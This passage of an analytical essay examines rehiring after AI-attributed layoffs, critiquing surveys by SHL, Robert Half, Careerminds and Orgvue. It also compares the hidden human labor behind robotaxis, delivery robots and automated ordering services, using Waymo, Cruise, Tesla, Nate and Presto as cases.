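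Taco Bell adjusted its use of ordering software during the rollout. The software failed on both rare and ordinary orders, and employees stepped in when it did, but the company never returned order-taking to them generally.

### McDonald's tries again

McDonald's returned order-taking to its employees in mid-2024, when it ended a two-year trial of IBM's software at more than 100 restaurants, according to Fortune (2024). Just over a month later, Taco Bell announced that it was expanding its own use of voice ordering.

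McDonald's has since changed its mind, and in September 2026 it announced ArchIQ, a system that takes drive-through orders, tracks stock and checks bags before they leave the window. The US rollout will begin in 2027. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), the company says its voice agent is more than 90% accurate and will free at least 50 hours of labor per restaurant each week.

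Fifty hours is a little over one full-time job. If McDonald's 90% accuracy figure counts whole orders, up to one in ten contains a mistake. If it counts single items, a four-item order would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), assuming the errors are independent. The bag check might catch some of these mistakes before the customer drives away.

McDonald's reversal in 2024 showed that one supplier's software wasn't good enough for the company at the time, but it was a poor guide to what the company would attempt two years later.

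### Why IBM's hiring is not a reversal

IBM often appears in lists of companies that regretted replacing people with AI. Its AI human resources agent reportedly answers 94% of employees' queries, and IBM is expanding entry-level hiring. Some commentators take the hiring as proof that the automation failed.

That would follow only if the new employees were answering the queries. A company that automates part of its HR department can spend the savings on programmers or salespeople, so its total headcount may grow even if the agent works perfectly. Hiring for other work doesn't show whether the software can do the job IBM gave it.

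The 94% is a share of queries rather than of work, so the reduction in human work could be smaller. Suppose the agent answers questions that used to take HR staff three minutes each, and the other 6% take 30 minutes each. The average query would then have gone from 4.6 minutes of human time to 1.8, a reduction of about 61%.

In an actual reversal, HR staff would take back some of the agent's share of queries, or IBM would hire people to redo the agent's answers. Either change could show up in the hours HR staff spend on queries, but not in IBM's total headcount. Reporting those hours per IBM employee would keep company growth from distorting the comparison.

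## How common reversals are

Nobody has a reliable count of automation reversals. The staffing firm Robert Half found in 2026 that about a third of US employers that had cut jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar jobs, but this figure doesn't measure how many jobs came back. In a survey by the employee-testing company SHL, 19.1% of American respondents said their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. Across the US workforce, that would be about 30 million people, roughly 170 times the number of job cuts that employers had attributed to AI since the start of 2025. Employers also blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and rehiring after those layoffs is weak evidence about what AI can do.

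### Four surveys that count different things

Most of the percentages in circulation come from four surveys, from SHL, Robert Half, Careerminds and Orgvue. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post, gives the fullest description of SHL's method. Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026) appears to describe the survey behind the company's rehiring figure. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* covers the Careerminds poll, and Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports the results of the Orgvue survey.

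| Survey | Date | Who answered | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | June and July 2026 | 1,029 US and 1,007 UK employed adults | 19.1% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI had replaced them and their employer had asked them back | Tests for assessing employees |
| Robert Half | Apparently April 2026 | More than 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% of those whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI had restored the same or similar jobs | Recruitment and contract staff |
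| Careerminds | February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% of organizations with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs | Career help for laid-off workers |
| Orgvue | Published April 2025 | More than 1,000 senior business leaders | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions | Workforce planning software |

All four sponsors could gain business if employers came to believe that AI layoffs often go wrong. That doesn't make their numbers false, but it is a reason to check what each sponsor counted. SHL counted workers, while Robert Half counted employers, so a company that restored one job out of 500 counts as much in Robert Half's figure as a company that restored all 500.

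### SHL's 19.1%

Reports disagree about what the 19.1% is a share of. The headline of Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, makes it a share of the US workers AI had replaced, but the article itself makes it a share of all American respondents. SmarterArticles agrees with the article. So does the combined figure of 16% for both countries, which is what the two national samples produce if each percentage covers everyone in them:

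(19.1% × 1,029 + 13% × 1,007) ÷ 2,036 = 16.1%

The result would be similar if the two samples contained about the same number of replaced workers, so this isn't proof. But the figure is more likely a share of all respondents, and that implies an implausible number of replaced workers. The US has about 155 million wage and salary jobs. For comparison, Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts and records the reasons employers give. Hong reports that employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 121,401 from January to October 2026.

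19.1% × 155 million = about 30 million people

54,836 + 121,401 = 176,237 job cuts

30 million ÷ 176,237 = about 170

Even counting layoffs for every reason, the US cuts announced in 2026 fall far short of 30 million. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that AI accounted for about 21% of them, so the total was roughly 570,000, or 2% of 30 million.

Challenger's count certainly misses some people. Small firms don't announce layoffs, some employers keep quiet about AI, and a company can drop outsourced workers without cutting any jobs of its own, as Klarna did. But the count would have to miss more than 99% of AI layoffs for SHL's figure to be right, even if every laid-off worker had been invited back.

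SHL couldn't have measured the headline's version with this sample, though that version is easier to believe because 19.1% of 176,237 is only about 34,000 people. If 176,237 of 155 million workers had lost their jobs to AI, a random sample of 1,029 would include about one of them.

About 197 Americans nevertheless told SHL that this had happened to them. Some may have been thinking of a task, a shift or a freelance contract they lost to software for a while. Others may have clicked "yes" without reading the question carefully. This is a common problem in online surveys, and it matters most when the real experience is rare. The rate was 24% among workers aged 18 to 24. They have had the least time to lose a job and be asked back, though they may also work in jobs that AI affects more.

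SHL also surveyed only people who had jobs. This excluded anyone AI had replaced who was still out of work, so the survey can't show what share of replaced workers are invited back. An invitation also doesn't mean that the person went back. Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) defines AI rebounding, SHL's name for the trend, as employees returning to the same job, which blurs the difference between being invited back and returning.

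The survey is more useful on what people would want before returning. About 51% wanted a substantial pay increase and 42% wanted guaranteed job security, while only 8% said they would refuse to return under any circumstances. However, these answers come from the same people whose accounts of being replaced are in doubt.

### What employers report

Robert Half's survey is better evidence because hiring managers are more likely than workers to know why a job ended and whether anyone filled it again. But its denominator is also unclear in some accounts. Hong gives the 32% as a share of managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI, and a Robert Half executive described it the same way to WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, however, refers to "3 in 10 employers", which sounds like a share of all employers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang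 effect* (2026) gives the figure as about 29% of all surveyed companies.

TechSpot and Hong list nearly the same reasons with nearly the same percentages, so they are probably describing the same survey. If so, both figures can be right only if 91% of employers (29 ÷ 32) had cut jobs because of AI. Orgvue's figure was 39%, and in a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced agent staffing because of AI. The narrower denominator, employers that had cut jobs because of AI, is therefore probably correct.

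Multiplying 32% by those two shares suggests that roughly 6 to 12% of employers have cut jobs because of AI and then restored at least some of them. The estimate is crude because it combines surveys of different people at different times, but it is much lower than "3 in 10".

Managers restored some jobs for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the software. In the US survey, 39% of the managers who restored jobs cited higher business demand, while 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organization that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said AI needed more human oversight than expected. In Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 managers, higher demand tied for the most common reason, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, and 37% said their teams hadn't fully or consistently adopted the AI tools.

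The managers could evidently give several reasons, and the published percentages don't show how many restored jobs only because AI fell short.

Careerminds found far more rehiring. Of the organizations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and half of the jobs, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. If every organization had cut the same number of jobs, these answers would put the share of jobs refilled somewhere between 26 and 60%:

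| Share of organizations | Jobs refilled, lowest | Jobs refilled, highest |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 0% | 25% |
| 32.7% | 25% | 50% |
| 35.6% | 50% | 100% |
| Average for all | 26% | 60% |

The two results are hard to reconcile, since one has 68% of organizations refilling at least a quarter of the jobs and the other has only 32% restoring any. Differences in who was polled might explain part of the gap. HR professionals may know about rehiring across a whole company, while a hiring manager knows mostly about one department, and Careerminds polled only people who had recently made layoffs. But the results are so far apart that we can't put much confidence in either as an estimate for employers in general.

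### The 55% who regret their layoffs

Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, credits Forrester with the finding that 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI. Forrester probably took the figure from Orgvue, whose survey had found the same percentage 16 months earlier, but ITPro treats Orgvue's survey as separate from Forrester's research.

If the finding came from Orgvue's survey, it changed considerably as it was repeated. The survey's 55% applied only to the 39% of leaders who had made people redundant because of AI, so about 21% of all the leaders admitted a mistake. They admitted "wrong decisions about those redundancies", which could mean they chose the wrong people or cut too many at once, but still thought the software worked. The survey also dates from early 2025, so it can't reflect experience with the much better models released since.

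The share of employers that regret layoffs is a poor substitute for the share that brought people back. A company may regret a layoff but be unable to reverse it because the person it wants back has taken another job or the budget for the position is gone. It may also restore a job because business has picked up, even if it doesn't regret the cut.

### Forecasts that harden as they circulate

Two Gartner forecasts are easy to confuse. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organizations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon the plan. This forecast is about cuts that don't happen, not rehiring. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Because this forecast is about the share of companies that rehire,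 it could come true even if each of them rehired very few people.

The forecast quoted most often in late 2026 is Gartner's estimate of how many employees displaced by AI will be rehired. In June, Gartner (2026) expected "up to 30%" of them to be rehired by 2029, a wording that would also fit 5%. By September, Gartner (2026) had dropped "up to" and predicted that 30% would need to be rehired, often at a significantly higher cost. According to SmarterArticles, a Gartner analyst later said the figure was an average and would be closer to 40% for large enterprises. Gartner's announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at 30%, and the firm sells advice on this kind of workforce planning.

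Forrester's *Predictions 2026* expects employers to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Gartner expects rehiring to cost more, partly because of recruitment and training. Both could be right about different companies. But a company that blames AI for cutting a job and then fills it in a cheaper country may simply have moved the job abroad without ever automating it.

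### What payroll records add

Payroll records have an advantage over surveys because they show who actually returned. TechSpot mentions a November 2025 analysis that covered 2.4 million workers at 142 companies worldwide and found a steady recent rise in rehiring. The data came from Visier, which sells software for analyzing workforces.

Ordinary payroll records don't show whether software did a job between a worker's departure and return. They also track people rather than work. If a company replaces a copywriter with AI and later hires a different copywriter, a human is doing the work again, but the records show no rehire. If the company lays off a copywriter and brings her back a year later as a sales manager, the records show a rehire even though AI may still be writing the copy.

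The rise in rehiring would be more informative if it were compared with rehiring in jobs that AI could hardly have affected. Long before chatbots, construction firms and car factories often laid off workers when demand fell and recalled them when it recovered. If rehiring had risen as much among electricians as among customer service agents, AI would be an unlikely cause.

Many companies also hire and cut staff at the same time. In a Resume.org survey reported by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 92% of companies planned to hire in 2026 and 55% planned to reduce their headcount, so at least 47% planned both. As with IBM, new hiring isn't a reversal if it is for different work.

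### Layoffs that AI didn't cause

Challenger records the reasons employers give for layoffs, and employers have some incentive to cite AI even when it isn't the cause, a practice called AI washing. A layoff attributed to new technology sounds better to investors than one attributed to weak sales.

There is fairly good evidence that companies blame AI for job cuts that have other causes, though it comes mostly from research firms and surveys of managers. Gartner's Kathy Ross said in February 2026 that broader economic conditions, not automation alone, had influenced most recent workforce reductions. Fortune (2026) reports on a separate Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce, but many had made cuts regardless of how far they had adopted AI. ITPro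 reports that Forrester found companies often use AI as an excuse for cuts they make because of the economy or what they expect AI to do later.

Some companies cut jobs before software has taken over the work. Nita Chhinzer, a management professor at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that this is probably one of the first times companies have made "proactive cuts where the financial savings hadn't happened yet". Executives who do this may sincerely believe that the software will take over, so the problem is different from dishonesty. But if it never does, there is no automation to reverse.

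What we can learn from a rehire depends on why the job went:

| Why the employer cut the job | What rehiring may show |
|---|---|
| Software was already doing the work | The software did it badly, or there was more work than before |
| The employer expected software to do the work soon | The forecast was wrong or premature |
| Sales were weak, or the company had hired too many people | Business recovered |

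Suppose employers blame AI for 100 job cuts, but weak sales caused 60 of them. If sales recover and employers refill 30 of those 60, a survey could report that they had reversed 30% of AI layoffs, even though the software was still doing all the work it had taken over.

AI can still affect jobs even when some firms engage in AI washing. In a worldwide survey by S&P Global, the share of firms reporting that AI had reduced their employment over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had increased it. SHRM, an association of HR professionals, finds that since November 2022 demand for labor has fallen more in occupations where more jobs face a high risk of displacement. AI may have contributed to that pattern, but it could also partly reflect other changes in those occupations.

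Much of AI's effect on jobs may never appear as layoffs. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, HR executives say the effect is more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring. A company that uses AI instead of replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, and if it later decides to fill those jobs, it posts an ordinary job advertisement. Challenger's count would miss the automation, and surveys about restoring eliminated jobs could easily miss the reversal.

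Companies also have reasons to keep a reversal quiet. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, which makes it embarrassing to undo them. Reversals could therefore be more common than the news suggests, even though SHL's own figure is far too high.

None of the surveys or payroll figures measures reversals well. A better study would record how many hours people spent on a task before an employer automated it, soon afterwards, and a year or two later, and adjust for any change in the amount of work. Researchers could do a cheaper version by matching job postings to positions the same employer had cut. They would still need to know whether the employer was replacing software that had failed or hiring because business had grown.

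## What the cases share and where they differ

People's share of the work ranges from under 1% of the distance that Baemin's robots cover to virtually every order that Nate allegedly processed.

| Case | Human role | Best figure for human input | Disclosed? | Trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Walk Out | Checked recordings, labeled video | 700 reviews per 1,000 sales (2022) | Partly, after press reports | Down, according to Amazon | Left Amazon's supermarkets, spread to other firms' sites |
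| Waymo | Advise cars on request | About 11 seconds of paid time per mile (2026) | Role and staffing, but not the request rate | Down, according to Waymo | Growing |
| Cruise | Advised cars on request | About 14 seconds of paid time per mile (2023) | After a press report | Unknown | Closed after a crash |
| Tesla robotaxis | Safety monitors, remote driving | 240 seconds per mile with a monitor, unknown without | Monitors visible, remote driving rate withheld | Monitors mostly gone in Austin | Growing from a small base |
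| Kiwibot | Set waypoints | An instruction every 5 to 10 seconds (2019) | Not on its website | Unknown | Still uses operators |
| Baemin robots | Take over when needed | 0.8% of distance (2026) | Yes | Interventions per delivery down by about seven-eighths | Operating with too few orders |
| NEO | Control the robot's body | 5 minutes to load three items (2025) | Yes, to buyers | Unknown | On sale |
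| Nate | Placed orders | Virtually all orders (alleged) | No (alleged) | Bots took over some from late 2021 | Shut down, founder charged |
| Presto Voice | Entered orders | 100% of orders, then about 70% with newer software | After an SEC inquiry began | Down | Settled with the SEC, sold |
| Builder.ai | Wrote apps with software's help | One or two outsourced developers per app (2024) | Partly | Unknown | Collapsed after overstating sales |
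| Klarna | Answer calls and harder chats | About a third of chats, plus calls | Yes | Roughly steady | Kept the assistant |
| Ford | Review designs, train AI tools | 350 engineers added over three years | Yes | Up | Topped a quality survey |
| Commonwealth Bank | Answer calls | 45 job cuts withdrawn | After a union dispute | Calls apparently up | Reversed the layoff |
| Taco Bell | Rescue orders | Staff stepped in on 30% of test visits (2025) | An outside firm measured it | No newer figure | Expanded |

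The amount of human work behind a system is a poor guide to how the company fared. Cruise paid for about as much assistant time per mile as Waymo, but Cruise closed and Waymo kept growing. Builder.ai had a working code generator but failed because of its finances.

### Why the last share of the work stays human

Automating a rare situation takes longer and saves less labor than automating a common one. Suppose engineers need 1,000 recorded examples of a situation before they can trust software with it. Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week in February 2026. If a situation occurs every 1,000 miles, they would collect the examples in less than two days. If an agent spends 30 seconds on each occurrence, automating it would save 33 hours of work a week. For a situation that occurs every 10 million miles, collecting the examples would take 48 years, and automating it would save 30 seconds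 every two and a half weeks.

Simulation can supply examples faster, but the saving is still tiny, so it makes sense to keep a person available. The main exception is a rare event that affects many cars at once, such as San Francisco's power cut.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave Senator Markey some evidence that common problems disappear first. In its reply, which his office published with Interiano's letter, the company said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. If other interactions stayed constant per mile, the total per mile fell by about 89%. But the obstacles' share would also have fallen if other interactions had become more common, and Motional didn't publish a total.

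Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, has seen a similar change. Wong interviewed five of its remote operators for *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. One recalled that cars used to stop behind parked vehicles and wait for guidance, but now they usually drive around them. Operators still help when a traffic officer redirects cars, but they spend more of their time on passengers. One frightened rider called because the car had made a normal U-turn in fast traffic, a call that better driving software wouldn't have prevented.

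Low wages weaken the incentive to automate the remaining work. An engineering project that costs $1 million and eliminates 50,000 hours of work a year pays for itself in one year if the workers earn $20 an hour. At the $2 an hour that Kiwi reportedly paid in Colombia, it takes ten years.

Cheap labor matters less at Waymo. Keeping 70 agents on duty takes about 613,000 hours a year, which would cost roughly 6 cents a mile at an assumed $20 an hour. Even at American wages, the potential savings are small. A stronger reason for Waymo to reduce requests is that a car waiting for an answer can block a street.

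### When corrections reduce later work

Motional says it can train its software on driving paths that its agents have reviewed. Those reviews reduce later work only if similar situations come up again and engineers retrain the model.

Baemin and Presto both reduced the share of work done by people, but neither has shown how much of the improvement came from human corrections. Nate had hundreds of people placing orders, but its automation rate allegedly stayed near zero until late 2021. Online stores keep changing their pages, so a record of the clicks needed to place an order can soon go out of date.

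Waymo has apparently also tried withholding help. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor who looked after Waymo's cars at San Francisco depots. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the interview, reports that Waymo and the contracting firm Transdev discouraged staff from clearing traffic jams at the depots because they thought the cars would never learn to resolve jams if people always moved them. Staff stepped in anyway when 50 cars were stuck and passersby were shouting at them.

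The policy might help engineers find out which maneuvers work. But a jam that nobody resolves provides no example of the right move, and a rule against stepping in lowers the number of interventions even if the cars don't improve.

### Why companies withhold the figures

Companies have some reason to fear that people will misread an intervention rate. Amazon's 700 reviews per 1,000 sales became a story about live surveillance, and Cruise's session every few miles sounded as if staff were constantly rescuing the cars. Publishing the human time per unit as well would reduce this risk. Waymo came close in its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), which gives staffing and weekly mileage but not how often the cars ask for help.

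Competitors could also learn from a current rate. Publishing a year-old rate would reveal less, but none of the seven firms gave Markey even an old one. Nuro, another of the seven, said that detailed answers could create security vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable concern about a network design, but a count of requests would hardly help an attacker.

Companies probably keep some automation rates secret for marketing reasons, since they do publish rates that sound good. Presto advertised 95% and Baemin 99.2%. Saniger, Nate's founder, allegedly called its automation data a trade secret while hiding it from his own staff. A company could claim that its data was a trade secret whether it had a good rate or no automation at all, so the claim isn't evidence of either.

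### How to tell support from substitution

Human help is temporary support if the software does most of the job and needs less help per unit as the service grows. It is a substitute if people do the job that customers think the machine is doing. Some signs are visible from outside, while others require company records:

| Sign | Temporary support | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per unit | Falls as volume grows | Stays about the same |
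| Staffing | Grows more slowly than sales | Grows in step with sales |
| Reasons for help | Old ones disappear and rarer ones remain | Ordinary units keep needing help |
| A shortage of staff | Most units still finish, or stop safely and wait | Ordinary units pile up |
| Speed | Only unusual units are slow | Every unit takes as long as a person needs |

Staff shortages are especially revealing because companies seldom plan them. When a natural disaster hit the Philippines in 2021, Nate's orders piled up. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over safely by themselves, according to Wong, but an operator still had to spend hours checking on them and calling passengers.

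Human time per unit may stay flat while the software improves, because the company keeps entering harder cities. The fairest comparison is therefore of the same streets, stores or websites over time.

If the allegations are true, Nate's contractors were a substitute, at least until bots took over some of the orders in late 2021.

Waymo's agents count as support because they work only a small fraction of the hours that human drivers would. It is less clear that this support is shrinking, because California's figures for long stops don't show the improvement that Waymo reports. At February's ratio, the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls would need about 105 agents on duty. A new headcount well below that would show that the labor per car had fallen.

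The public data on Just Walk Out are too thin to show whether human review was temporary support. Shoppers could leave without waiting for a reviewer, but late receipts suggest that many bills had to wait for one. The system's later spread is some evidence that the support was temporary, but the only public review rate is from 2022. Review rates from 2022 and 2026 for the same camera-based store, with its setup unchanged, would probably settle the question.

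### Who the workers are

Most of what is known about remote operators' conditions comes from their employers. Interiano and the other executives who answered Markey described them in early 2026:

| Company | Location | Typical shift | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours, three or four days a week | Recorded sessions, performance metrics |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Almost 7 hours of active work, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes | Screen recording, live observation |
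| Tesla | Texas, California | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Random audits, software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 9 hours | Scores for correctness and handling time |

Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. It also scores handling time, which adds pressure to work quickly. Outside firms help supervise the agents in the Philippines. Aurora's remote staff are its own employees and can receive bonuses and shares.

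None of the letters gives a wage, and Markey hadn't asked for one. Pay for other hidden work varies widely. TechSpot reports that workers who helped train ChatGPT often earned as little as $15 an hour, without benefits. That is more than seven times what Kiwi's operators reportedly earned.

Pony.ai gives new operators about a month of training, followed by about six months under an experienced colleague. Sun Jian (a pseudonym), a former driving instructor, joined in 2021 as an in-car safety operator and moved to remote assistance when the company began testing without anyone aboard. Sun and two of the other operators Wong interviewed now lead teams. Wong doesn't report their pay.

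Cheon and Shin found that in Seoul, the operators who follow delivery robots also drive them manually to their waiting positions each morning. Shop staff, who don't work for the robot companies, are also under pressure to open the robots' lids quickly. If they are slow, the app keeps beeping and someone calls them.

The contractor Reist interviewed had an entry-level job at Waymo's San Francisco depots, cleaning sensors and interiors, restarting faulty cars and checking software updates. The contractor also said that operators in the Philippines can take control of a stuck car, which contradicts Waymo's letter to Markey, but a depot worker is a weaker source on what happens in a control room than on depot work.

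The depot workers interviewed in Nashville were much happier than the San Francisco worker. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, summarizes Business Insider's interviews with former Lyft drivers who now inspect, charge and clean Waymo's cars at a depot that Lyft runs. One strongly preferred the consistent hours, and another liked the work more but missed talking to passengers. Lyft arranged these interviews, and the San Francisco worker spoke to a left-wing magazine that is openly hostile to Waymo, so neither account can be taken to represent depot workers in general.

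Remote workers' job security depends on whether fleets grow faster than each car's need for help shrinks. According to Wong, Goldman Sachs estimates that there are now six vehicles for each remote worker and could be 26 by 2035. It also expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to 6 million in 2035. Together, these forecasts imply that the number of remote jobs would rise from about 1,200 to 230,000.

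Waymo has 43 cars for each agent on duty, but keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 294 full-time employees, or one for every ten cars. Goldman's lower figure of six vehicles per worker may also count employees rather than people on duty.

Safety drivers have less reason for optimism, because companies intend to remove them. Bangor University asks whether safety driving in London is a new skilled occupation or temporary work that companies need only until the technology is reliable enough. Temporary work seems more likely, given that both Tesla and Pony.ai moved their safety staff out of the cars.

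### Where the labor goes in a robotaxi service

A company that automates the driving still has to find someone to do the rest of the driver's job. Leah Kaplan, a systems engineering researcher at George Washington University, says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people easily forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before".

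Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, drew on interviews, direct observation and government occupation data to study how taxi services reorganize this work. They identify three patterns:

- **Distributing** splits one role's tasks among several others. A taxi driver judges the road, reassures passengers and cleans the car, but a robotaxi company gives those tasks to remote agents, rider support and depot crews.
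- **Consolidating** combines tasks in a new or larger role. A depot worker who cleans, charges and inspects many cars is a likely example.
- **Scaffolding** creates roles to support the automated system. Copying data from the cars onto external drives, as San Francisco's depot staff do, probably belongs here, since an ordinary taxi doesn't need it.

Depots probably take more labor than remote assistance. Waymo and Lyft planned to open a second Nashville depot in October 2026 with about 70 full-time workers, half of them former ride-hailing drivers. Landymore doesn't say how many cars the depot would serve. If it served 100 to 300, each driving as far as Waymo's average car did in February, it would take 25 to 76 seconds of paid work per mile, compared with about 11 for remote assistance.

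Roadside help can be expensive too. A Waymo car can't leave if a passenger has left a door open, so the company has used Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers, to find someone to close it. Drivers have reported earning up to $24 for closing a door and $80 for a tow, according to Fortune (2026), but they can spend up to an hour looking for the car.

If Waymo had to pay someone $24 to close a door after one trip in 40, doors would cost it as much as all its remote assistance, again assuming that agents cost $20 an hour. Waymo called the problem "not too common", so the total cost of closing doors is probably lower. But a job that needs someone on the spot can cost far more than a few seconds of remote advice.

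Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, estimated costs from observations of commercial services, documents and 27 expert interviews. In their model, replacing taxis with robotaxis would eliminate 57 to 76% of frontline jobs, leaving 24 to 43 of every 100. Since Waymo's remote agents take only about 4 to 6% of a driver's time, most of the remaining jobs would presumably be outside the control room. Wages across those jobs would be higher overall, but displaced drivers wouldn't necessarily earn more, because many might not get one.

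In the model, costs also depend heavily on how many vehicles each worker supports, though companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. Keeping the cars busy matters even more. If a car costs $100 a day in equipment and depot space however far it drives, that is 53 cents a mile at 190 miles a day, about Waymo's average in February, and 40 cents a mile at 250 miles a day. The 13-cent saving is more than twice the estimated cost of all Waymo's remote assistance.

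Lower operating costs haven't yet made rides cheaper. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the US and China, although the gap has narrowed. A driver can account for over half the cost of a conventional taxi, but a robotaxi needs expensive hardware, extra maintenance and a control center. Companies may also be charging more to recover development costs.

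Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company isn't eliminating human jobs because it will still need technicians and operators (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). It will need them, but the cost model suggests there would be far fewer of them than drivers.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, offers a more optimistic figure. Fortune China (2026) reports its estimate that every 1,000 autonomous vehicles built and deployed in a year require about 190 workers. That ratio counts the vehicles added each year, not all those on the road. The group's scenario has 9 million vehicles entering service over 15 years, or 600,000 a year, which gives 114,000 jobs. If all 9 million were still in use at the end, that would be about 13 jobs per 1,000 vehicles. The estimate covers manufacturing, distribution and repair but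 apparently leaves out cleaners and remote agents, so it is of little use for judging how many people a robotaxi fleet needs.

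## What hidden labor and reversals do to beliefs and forecasts about AI

People can overrate a machine when they don't know staff are helping it, and underrate it once they find out. Robotaxi forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but in September 2026 it had only a few hundred without safety drivers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that by 2024 Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. Hidden labor explains little of Musk's error, but discovering it helps explain why some skeptics were slow to give Waymo credit.

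### Names, demonstrations and disclosure

Dixon (2020), in *Autonowashing*, proposed the title word, modeled on "greenwashing", for overstating what automated vehicles can do. According to Gizmodo, Dixon describes it as the gap between how media and marketing present a vehicle and what it can do, including how much human supervision it needs. The paper cites studies finding that such descriptions affect what users think a system can do and, later, how they use it. The Next Web (2020), which interviewed Dixon, noted that overselling could damage road safety, although safety is one of the technology's main selling points.

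In a car with driver assistance, the customer does the overlooked labor. The driver has to watch the road and take over when the software fails, much as Tesla's safety monitors did in its first robotaxis. An owner who doesn't realize this may stop watching the road.

The name of a driver-assistance system can by itself affect what drivers think is safe to do while using it. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers for a study released in 2019. Teoh gave them only the systems' names, without the carmakers or any description. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the four other names. About 6% thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, twice the share for the others.

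Drivers also underestimated Cadillac's Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, yet at least two-thirds of those asked about it didn't think it was safe to take their hands off the wheel. Some drivers had presumably already heard of Autopilot, so the survey measured the effect of Tesla's reputation as well as that of the name.

Demonstrations can mislead in a similar way if people don't learn who took part. In *Alex Roy’s Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy (Winter 2019/2020)*, Roy complains about public demonstrations that lead to headlines like "Self-Driving Truck Drives Cross Country" that don't mention the safety driver aboard. A reader of that headline can't tell how often the driver touched the wheel.

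There is less evidence about what happens when a company discloses human help. The best-known disclosure experiment tested the reverse, telling people they were dealing with a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold about as well as proficient salespeople. When it said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by almost 80%. The software was equally capable in both cases, so customers were reacting to the disclosure.

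Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment, in which people rate a machine before and after learning that human workers help it. A good version would tell one group only that workers are involved and another group how much they do, because workers are involved in both Baemin's delivery robots and Nate's shopping app, but the two differ greatly in how much of the work the machine does.

Investors also respond to AI claims. A 2019 MMC Ventures review found that European AI start-ups attracted 15 to 50% more money per funding round than other technology companies, though it could find evidence of AI that matched the label at only about 60% of them. This doesn't prove that the label attracted the money, because AI start-ups may differ in other ways, such as how much computing they need to buy. Teleperformance's shares fell after Klarna published one month of chatbot results, which is more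 direct evidence that investors act on such claims before anyone has checked them.

### Dismissing a machine after its helpers come to light

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described robotaxi skeptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered the cars off San Francisco's streets. The order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept operating and opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week across its cities.

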